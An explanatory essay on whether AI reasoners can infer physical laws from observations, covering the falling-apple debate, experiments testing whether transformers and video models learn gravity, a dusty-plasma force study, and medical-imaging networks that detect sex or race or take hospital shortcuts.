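No reasoner, however intelligent, could identify the cause of the fall from these frames. If the room were inside a spaceship accelerating at 9.8 m/s², far from any planet, the camera would record the same frames. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the frames' probabilities under each. Here the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

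A precise enough camera could tell the two apart, because a planet's gravity weakens with height. Under Newton's law, the pull is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the planet's centre, so going up by a small height *h* reduces the pull by a fraction of about 2*h*/*R*, where *R* is the planet's radius. For Earth, with a radius of 6,371 km, this is about 3 parts in 10 million per metre. While one apple falls a metre, an apple that started a metre higher would fall 0.3 micrometres less.

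General relativity's correction to Newton's theory at Earth's surface is smaller still. It is roughly *GM*/(*Rc*²), or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Even with a perfect camera, a reasoner could not attribute this difference to relativity, because a slightly heavier planet would produce it under Newton's law. Another part of the correction depends on the apple's speed, but it is only a few parts in 10 million billion after a one-metre fall.

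| Effect during a one-metre fall | Distance | Share of a 1 mm pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Air resistance | a few millimetres | several pixels |
| Weaker gravity one metre higher up | 0.3 micrometres | 1/3,000 |
| Two apples half a metre apart converging towards Earth's centre | 0.08 micrometres | 1/13,000 |
| General relativity's correction | 0.7 nanometres | 1/1,400,000 |
| Pull from another apple half a metre away | 0.003 nanometres | 1/370,000,000 |

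Air resistance is roughly ten thousand times as large as the effect that would distinguish a planet from a spaceship. The reasoner would have to account for air resistance almost perfectly before it could tell the two apart.

Even an exact measurement of how gravity changes with height would not determine the form of the law of gravity. If the pull is proportional to 1/*r*ⁿ, it weakens by a fraction *n*/*R* per metre of height, where *R* is the distance to the planet's centre in metres. An inverse-square law with the centre 6,371 km below gives the same change as an inverse-cube law with the centre about 9,560 km below. To choose between them, the reasoner would need another way to find *R*, such as measuring how much two apples side by side converge as they fall.

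### A physicist's objections

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputed the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). But titotal grants that the first frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. For example, if the apple turned slightly between two frames, marks near its middle would shift more than marks near its edge, and some would disappear round one side while others appeared on the other. A reasoner could take this as a sign that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object.

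However, each new frame soon adds less, just as a child learns less from each additional spoon they watch fall. titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first twenty.

titotal's main objection is that scientists have to isolate the thing they want to measure. In a video of two apples falling side by side, neither visibly moves towards the other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Newton's law gives the force between them as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, this is

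*F* = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

The post gives roughly this force, 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, but then uses the same number for the acceleration. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so for a 0.1 kg apple the number should be ten times larger, about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 1.2 days, not the five days given in the post. In ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometres, rather than titotal's figure of about 0.1 nanometres. This doesn't affect the argument, because 1.3 nanometres is still only about a millionth of a pixel.

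titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging many videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that pushes them together. In 1798 Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. He used a rod hanging from a thin wire, which twists under very small forces, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. As titotal writes, "This type of experiment cannot be conducted by accident."

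titotal also argues that Occam's razor would count against the right answer. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the reasoner would have to suppose that there is an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that things just accelerate downwards.

The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit, for example, shifts about 43 arcseconds, or 43/3,600 of a degree, more per century than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, which is close to astronomers' 1859 estimate.) A webcam pointed at an apple would not record such evidence.

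The post's pictures of an apple and a field of grass are computer graphics, and titotal points out that the code behind them included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently derived either law from those pictures would have been wrong about the rules that generated them.

### What defenders can say in reply

The most direct reply is that titotal refutes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would prove or even prefer it. titotal acknowledges this reading but finds it uninteresting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so merely including a theory is no achievement. The claim is interesting only if the AI ranks the theory high enough to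 spend effort on it.

The history of relativity gives some support to the view that a very capable reasoner could infer a lot from little data. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that there was almost no experimental evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed when Einstein began work on one in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through deep space, where dropped objects would fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same.

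Einstein therefore started from the same ambiguity that makes it impossible to identify gravity from webcam footage. A very capable reasoner that noticed it might take the same step. But Einstein also knew the equations of electricity and magnetism, which rested on decades of experiments whose results can't be found in a video of an apple. He had already built special relativity, his theory of motion and light, partly on those equations. Even with that knowledge, he made serious mistakes and did not reach the final equations of general relativity until November 1915.

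Zahavy is less optimistic about machines. He argues that a system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have kept Newton's theory, because the theory's errors were already close to zero. He thinks today's language models cannot invent the premises of a new theory but could plausibly work out its consequences. He argues from one historical case and does not test any model, so his paper does not establish what a superintelligence could do.

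Another reply is that a frame contains much more than the position of an apple. Commenters on *That Alien Message* suggested that a video of a falling rock could reveal the density of the air, the structure of the camera from lens flare, and the composition of the rock from its appearance. Shadows would also show where the light comes from. Other commenters objected that a colour camera reduces the spectrum of light to three numbers per pixel, which destroys most of the evidence about what things are made of. They added that a system that knew no chemistry would have to calculate the properties of minerals from basic physics before it could recognise any.

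The frames also don't show the apple's actual size or distance. An apple 7 cm wide that falls at 9.8 m/s² looks the same as one 14 cm wide that is twice as far away and falls at 19.6 m/s². The time between frames is unknown too. The earlier calculation gave an answer in m/s² only because it assumed the pixel size and the frame rate. Other clues, such as the shape of water drops on the apple, might supply the scale, but using them would require a theory of how water behaves.

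Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that the laws of physics are not very complicated. Einstein's equations fit on one line in compact notation. They are much harder to solve than Newton's, but Solomonoff induction favours short programs regardless of how long they take to run. However, a program would also have to define the curvature and energy terms in that line, unless its language already included them. It is therefore unclear whether Solomonoff induction would initially give Einstein's theory a much lower probability than Newton's or only a slightly lower one.

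### The cost of getting from laws to pixels

To predict what a webcam will record, a program needs more than a short physical law. It also has to specify that there is a planet, that an apple is falling on it, where the camera is, and how the camera turns light into numbers. Hutter (2009) argues more generally in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of the universe is incomplete unless it includes the observer's place in it. A theory that every possible universe exists might be very short, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies which universe the observer is in and where.

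*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states Hutter's rule as choosing the theory that minimises length(theory) + length(observer's location). This rule can favour a worse law if that law is easier to connect to the pixels.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program based on real physics needs 100,000 bits to describe the laws of physics, the planet and the camera, plus 2,000 bits for each scene. A cruder program, which describes coloured patches sliding down the screen, needs only 10,000 bits to start with, but 5,000 for each scene because it has to describe every scene nearly from scratch. For one scene, the crude program is much shorter, at 15,000 bits compared with 102,000. The totals are equal at 30 scenes, and by 100 scenes the physics program needs 300,000 bits and the crude one 510,000.

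On figures like these, a few frames of one falling apple would favour the crude program, and many more frames of the same fall would barely help the physics program. Footage of different things, such as pendulums, rivers, tides and planets, would help the physics program more, because the same laws apply to all of them.

Defenders can answer that a single frame has 1.2 million bits, which may be enough for both the true laws and a long description of the camera. Nobody knows how many bits that description would take, or how many of the frame's bits depend on the laws of physics. If the true figures were much lower, the physics program could outperform its rival after only a few scenes.

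### Which version of the claim survives

A reasoner with enormous computing power could plausibly work out from a few frames that it was seeing a solid object speeding up in three dimensions. It could also list possible causes, including a distant mass and perhaps curved space and time. The stronger claim that the frames would establish general relativity fails because rival theories predict the same pixels.

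Greater intelligence would still help, because a better reasoner would think of more rival theories and see sooner which measurement could distinguish between them. In the apple example, it might ask for precise clocks at the top and bottom of a tower, because general relativity predicts that the upper clock runs slightly faster. But someone would still have to build and read the clocks.

Real AI systems seldom start from nothing. One that had read a physics textbook would already know why the apple was falling. A commenter on *That Alien Message* pointed out that the humans in Yudkowsky's story have a similar advantage, since they grew up in a rich world of their own before they saw the first grid. titotal also accepts that no real AI would be limited to a few frames. But more data of the same kind may not be enough, because trained models often fit their data without capturing the underlying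 structure, as Zahavy notes. An AI looking for an undiscovered law would also have no textbook to make up for what the camera cannot show.

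## Do models trained on observations find the laws behind them?

Researchers know the laws of a simulation they wrote, so they can check whether a model trained on its output has found them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated planets. It tested whether a model that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also found the law of gravity behind them, as Newton did.

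### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so an orbit became a sequence of tokens, like the words in a sentence. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one.

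R², a common score for predictions, is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The transformer scored above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

A model that had worked out the masses of a star and its planet and the distance between them would need only Newton's formula, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², to calculate the force between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces by training it further on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the force at the other points badly.

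In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that the model's predictions followed. For one sample of solar systems the search returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and for another *F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)). Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and three of the formulas left out distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

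The experiment is better evidence that the transformer had no usable law of gravity than that it had learned five wrong ones. A search for formulas always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, it will probably return a different one for each sample.

### The inductive bias probe

A poor answer about forces could have many causes, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They give a model a little data about a new task and examine how it predicts the rest.

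In a simple version, a counter starts on the first of five squares and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both end on the second square, so a model that keeps track of the square should treat them alike in any task that depends only on the square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and have it label new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and another measures how well they tell different squares apart. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A transformer whose top prediction for the next move was always legal scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

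For a planet and its star, the equivalent of the square is a state of six numbers, which give the two masses and the planet's relative position and velocity in two dimensions. The researchers multiply these numbers by fixed random weights and add the results to get a new quantity for every point on every orbit. They fine-tune a copy of the transformer on 100 values of this quantity to predict others. They do this for 100 different quantities, with a separate copy for each, and then compare the predictions for pairs of points. Two points with nearly the same state have nearly the same value of every such quantity, so a model that relied on the state would make similar predictions for both.

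The probe compares the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. It does not score individual predictions as right or wrong, because many rules fit 100 values. Unlike the oracle, the transformer often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states. A second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, did no better.

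Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models learn only what their training requires, instead of the laws behind their observations. Models trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. But when researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the boards often contained errors that did not change which moves were legal.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the problem is easy for anyone who recognizes it. By Newton's law, force times *r*² stays the same along an orbit because the masses do not change. In the example prompt, the star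 is at the origin and the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the position (−26.06, −7.01), where *r*² is 728.3. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), *r*² is 656.5, so the force must be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. All three models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they probably had trouble seeing that it applied. The test covered only five orbits, and newer models may do better.

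### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure partly to the 7,000 bins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but the network starts with a separate list of random numbers for each, as it would for two unrelated words, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

They looked for this knowledge in the original transformer with a linear probe, which tests whether some weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces a quantity of interest. For position, R² was only about 0.86. The network had the rough layout of space, but a circular orbit came out as a set of blurred clouds. A model without accurate positions cannot calculate accurate distances, let alone 1/*r*². (The network might have stored positions in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss, as Liu and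 colleagues acknowledge.)

In smaller experiments with simple waves, the error in this map, 1 − R², was roughly 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data.

Vafa's team had also tried using the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues identified a likely reason. A model that predicts each position from its own earlier predictions accumulates errors until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

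The improved model still did not work the way Newton's laws do when it could use the last 100 positions. Its internal numbers described the ellipse that the planet was following, as Kepler's account does. They represented the forces accurately only when the researchers limited the model to the last two positions.

| R² of the linear probe | Memory of 100 positions | Memory of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
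| Shape of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The formula for the falling apple's acceleration explains why two positions can be enough. Rearranged to predict the next position, it becomes

*r*(next) = 2*r*(now) − *r*(previous) + *at*²,

where *t* is the time between positions. Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. A model that remembers only two positions can improve on the straight line only by working out the acceleration *a*, which points towards the star and has size *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the star's mass. A model that remembers 100 positions has the alternative of fitting an ellipse and following it round.

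### Did the researchers put the physics in?

Liu and colleagues assumed that nearby places should have similar descriptions and that the next moment depends mainly on the last few. These assumptions suit many physical systems, and the inverse-square law was not built in. But they acknowledge that they tried a memory of exactly two positions because of Newton's mechanics, in which a planet's position and velocity determine its next move. Two successive positions provide both.

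Developers normally choose the model that predicts best. In this experiment that was the model with the longer memory, which resembled Kepler's approach. A developer who did not already know the answer would probably have kept it.

The simulation was also easier than the original one because every star had the same mass. If the masses had varied, the model would have needed at least a third position to work out how heavy the star was, since a planet with a given position and velocity turns more sharply around a heavy star than around a light one.

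The researchers found the force because they knew to look for it. As they point out, a linear probe can only test for a quantity that somebody has already thought of, and the network did not output an equation. Their experiment shows that a transformer can learn to calculate Newton's force from positions alone, given well-chosen assumptions, but it is much weaker evidence that one could lead people to a law nobody had thought of.

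More varied data might reduce the need for such assumptions. Suppose a collision knocks a planet off course. A model that follows the old ellipse will make wrong predictions until it has enough data on the new one, while a model that calculates forces could adjust after two positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that calculate forces will work better in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, training on enough disrupted orbits would favour Newton's approach because it predicts better, much as footage of many different scenes would favour the physics program over the crude one in the falling-apple example.

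### Physics in generated video

Models that learn from video have to find the objects before they can learn how the objects move. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) made this easy by using simulated balls on a plain background. In the simplest case, a ball crossed the screen at constant speed. After training on three million videos, the largest model had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls within the training range, close to the 0.010 error that the measuring method gave on correct videos. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger models reliably reduced it.

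The mistakes suggested that the models were imitating the most similar training video. One model was trained only on fast balls moving left or right. When it continued a video of a slow ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction for no reason. Another was trained only on red balls and blue squares, and when the first frames showed a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square. The researchers found no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind.

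Making the training videos more varied helped more than adding more of them. In scenes where several objects fell and collided, Kang and colleagues raised the number of object combinations in the training videos from 6 to 60. The share of implausible videos generated for new combinations dropped from 67% to 10%.

Those models were small and learned from scratch, whereas today's commercial video generators learn from huge collections of real footage and usually produce convincing motion. However, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it may be unclear whether the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or is just following a prompt that mentions falling.

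A better test is to change the physics and see whether the video changes correctly. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tried this with ten video models and 4,000 generated videos of household objects sliding, falling and colliding. Each prompt specified gravity, friction and starting speeds. To estimate the gravity in a generated video, the researchers reran their simulator with different values until the simulated motion matched the motion in the video.

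Even the best model had a typical gravity error of 73.5%, compared with 3.6% when the same method measured correct videos. In one case, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², but that model produced motion matching 11.8 m/s². Across all ten models, the gravity in the videos was almost unrelated to the gravity in the prompts.

The method has its own identifiability problem. A sliding object slows down at a rate of *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravity. A box with *μ* = 0.1 on Earth therefore slows about as quickly as one with *μ* = 0.6 on the Moon, and nobody could tell them apart from a video of the slide alone. The researchers therefore fixed friction at its true value while they estimated gravity.

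These results may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. Nearly all real footage comes from Earth, so a model could predict fairly well how things fall here and still fail to apply an instruction to set gravity to 1.62 m/s². The scoring is also strict, because some videos that the method could not measure count as errors of 100%. Further training on simulated videos reduced one model's gravity error from 94.9% to 69.1%, which is still far from correct.

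### The best evidence from video

A study from the same month had a more favourable result. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video models already trained on large collections of footage and fine-tuned them on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during earthquakes. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. The training penalty compared generated videos with correct ones and contained no physical law. Before fine-tuning, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

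The most demanding test concerned a subtle property of pendulums, which take slightly longer to swing back and forth when they swing further. The time for one full swing is approximately

*T* = *T*₀(1 + *θ*²/16),

where *T*₀ is the time for a very small swing and *θ* is the largest angle, in radians. A lamp that takes 2 seconds for a small swing takes about 2.15 seconds if it swings out to 60°. The training videos contained little evidence of this, because only about 1% of the clips showed swings beyond 45°. Yet when Li, Wang and colleagues gave the models two seconds of a swinging lamp to continue, five of the six made larger swings take longer.

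The models could have copied the rhythm of those two seconds, so the researchers replaced those seconds with an artificial swing whose timing did not depend on its size. Most of the effect remained. Four of the models also handled lamps shorter and longer than any in the training videos. They did not fall back on the nearest familiar length, which would have been the kind of imitation that Kang and colleagues had found.

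Starting from a single picture was much harder. When the picture showed a lamp held out at 60°, only one model usually produced the right motion, and in another model's videos the lamp stayed where it was, as if there were no gravity. A picture doesn't show how fast the lamp is moving, so a model has to guess. A wrong video may therefore come from a wrong guess about the starting speed rather than from a wrong law.

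Two other networks, trained only on the lamp videos, predicted ordinary swings more accurately than the best of the six. As with the orbits, the more accurate models generalized less well. When a scene contained three lamps, these two networks merged the lamps into one.

This is good evidence that video models can learn a law well enough to apply it somewhat beyond their training data. Training lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and test lengths from 0.70 to 1.76. The models did worse with sudden events. When a rocking block hit the floor, it lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost. The test was also less demanding in one respect than the inductive bias probe. Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in new cases, whereas Vafa's team also required the model to use what it had learned in a different task, such as calculating a force.

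The survey *World Models* (June 2026) concludes that video models capture regularities correlated with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether passively observing video can ever be enough to learn those laws. The lamp experiment makes this more plausible for smooth, repeated motion, though it tested only laws that physicists already knew.

### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

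Equation-finding programs have recovered known laws from data for years, usually with a lot of help. A method that Steven Brunton and colleagues published in 2016 starts from a list of possible terms and keeps the few that explain the data. For the cup of cooling tea, the list might include the time, the temperature gap and the square of the gap, and the program should keep only the gap. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

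The best case for new physics also comes from combining learning with built-in structure. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) studied a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with specks of dust floating in it. Such plasmas occur in Saturn's rings and in interstellar space. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (2022) had trained a machine learning model on simulations, then used it to measure forces on just one or two particles.

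The team, at Emory University, put 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, into argon plasma, where they floated roughly 5 mm above a metal electrode. A moving sheet of laser light lit them layer by layer while a camera recorded them, so the researchers could track every sphere in three dimensions. A magnet inside the electrode made the charged gas swirl and push the spheres around. This motion was essential because smaller groups of spheres tended to settle into rotating crystals. The distances between spheres in a crystal barely change, so the researchers could have learned little from them about how force depends on distance.

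The researchers assumed that each sphere's horizontal acceleration was the sum of three parts:

acceleration = pushes from the other spheres + push from the surroundings − drag × velocity.

A separate neural network learned each part. The researchers also supplied the assumptions that spheres exert forces on one another in pairs, that these forces point along the horizontal line between the two spheres, and that moving a pair sideways changes nothing. They used each sphere's average height as a clue to its size, since heavier spheres float lower. They did not specify how the forces vary with distance, or require two spheres to exert equal forces on each other.

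R² was above 0.99 in all five experiments on stretches of the recordings that the networks had not trained on. That score applies only to the sum of the three parts, so mistakes in one part that cancel mistakes in another would not lower it. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each sphere's mass once from its drag and once from its interactions with other spheres, and the two estimates agreed.

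The forces within a pair were often unequal. In one example, a sphere pushed its neighbour about twice as hard as the neighbour pushed back. At a larger height difference, one sphere attracted the other but was repelled by it. The cause is a stream of positive ions that flows down past each sphere and gathers below it. The spheres are negatively charged, so the gathered ions attract any sphere floating lower down, without an equal pull on the upper sphere. Physicists already expected such unequal forces, and the study added a precise measurement of them for individual pairs.

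Two other results contradicted common assumptions. The surrounding plasma weakens the repulsion between spheres, and the screening length describes how far the repulsion reaches. Theorists usually assume that this length depends only on the plasma, but Yu and colleagues found that it was longer for larger spheres. They also found that a sphere's charge was proportional to *m*^*p*, where *m* is its mass and *p* ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and was higher at higher gas pressures. In the simplest theory, *p* is always one third, so a sphere eight times as heavy as another carries twice the charge. With *p* = 0.80, it carries more than five times the charge.

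People did much of the discovery work. They chose the assumptions, fitted a standard formula for screened repulsion to the forces that the networks had learned, and noticed that the results disagreed with theory. The formula fitted well but not perfectly, so the researchers warn against overinterpreting the exact charges and screening lengths. The networks describe forces only for positions that occurred in the recordings, while a law would also have to predict the forces between spheres in plasmas that nobody had filmed.

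## What have AI systems found in images and signals that experts could not see?

The dusty-plasma networks measured forces that physicists had partly expected. In medicine, networks have detected things in images that experts could not see and had not thought to look for. Hospitals hold millions of images, with records of who the patients were and what happened to them later. A network can search for links between the images and the records even if no doctor has suggested any.

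To go beyond what doctors already think, a network has to learn from something other than their diagnoses, such as the patient's sex, a later illness or the patient's own report. For example, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

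A photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, shows the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the spot that gives the sharpest vision). Eye doctors look for disease in these photographs, but could not tell from them whether a patient was a man or a woman.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested them on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British research project, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service. The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC here is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

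The networks also estimated the age of the UK Biobank patients with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. But finding new information in an image does not always improve predictions. When Poplin and colleagues predicted who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years, the photograph alone gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.72 for SCORE, a standard risk calculator. Adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. Only 105 of the patients in this test had such an event, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

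To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers made maps highlighting the parts of each photograph that most influenced a prediction. Three eye doctors examined 100 maps for predictions of sex, without knowing what the networks were predicting. They found the optic disc highlighted in 78% of the maps and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps show which areas mattered, but not whether the networks used the disc's colour, shape or size. The maps also came from separate, smaller networks, which may have used different cues.

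Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet repeated the result. Another team has since repeated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their model, which doctors built without writing any code, identified sex correctly in 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. At the eye centre, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of those with disease at the fovea, so the fovea probably contains part of the cue.

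### Eye doctors learn the signs

Researchers at the University of British Columbia used a network to find possible signs that people could learn to recognize. They combined maps like Poplin's with feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network. They formed hypotheses from what they saw, then tested them by measuring the features in real photographs. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reports that men's retinas were darker around the optic disc and generally had more prominent blood vessels.

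The group eventually had nine hypotheses, and five held up in a new set of photographs, according to the conference summary *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*. Men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points than women's, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The hypothesis about the dark area around the disc also held up.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards, their scores were 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large improvement compared with the usual differences between individuals. They could still have made many mistakes. If scores typically varied by five percentage points, for example,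 the average would have risen from 50% to about 63%.

The signs people have identified do not fully explain the network's success. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple model that used measurements such as vessel angles, disc shape and the colour around the disc. Its AUC was 0.78 in young adults, well below Poplin's 0.97, although the two studies tested different people. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study from Kumejima in Japan, also concludes that the known features are insufficient. Among both men and women, people with more typically masculine retinas tended to have longer eyeballs, so eye size may be part of the cue.

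### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

The three main collections contained chest X-rays from 243,637 patients. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and was 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers then changed the models' inputs to try to find the cue. The table below gives some of their results, including some from an earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

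| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| List of diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |
| X-ray with any one ninth blanked out | 0.90–0.91 |
| One ninth of the X-ray only | 0.60–0.88 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

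In another test, the researchers removed everything except fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that some of the resulting images were X-rays, but the networks still predicted race well.

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue. Their tests make it unlikely that the networks relied on one part of the body or one obvious difference between patients. But a cue from how a machine exposes or processes an image would be spread across the whole image, so it would also remain if any one ninth of the image were removed.

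### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

A network can score well on medical images by using a shortcut. In a well-known example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, the models predicted pneumonia by learning where each X-ray had come from.

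A made-up example shows how well this can work. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 patients at hospital A have pneumonia but only 10 at hospital B. A network recognizes the hospital and nothing else, and gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one. Pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, at random. The chance that the first is from A and the second from B is

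300/310 × 990/1,690 = 0.57,

and in that case the network ranks them correctly. The chance that both are from the same hospital is 0.42, and their scores are then tied, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.57 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.78, although the network cannot detect pneumonia at all. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts, including the make of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on the skin, and chest drains. Doctors insert chest drains to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains to detect these conditions will find patients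 who are already being treated and miss those who still need treatment.

No single test can separate a discovery from a shortcut, because each one can miss something.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try the model at other hospitals | Reliance on one hospital's habits | Habits that hospitals share |
| Predict the answer from a suspected cue alone | Whether that cue would be enough | Several weak cues working together |
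| Match the groups for age, illness and so on | Whether known differences explain the result | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Blank out part of the image | Whether the model needs that part | Cues spread over the whole image |
| Change the brightness or framing with software | Whether such settings matter | Settings that software cannot imitate |
| Name a sign and measure it in new patients | Whether the sign is real | Signs that nobody can name |

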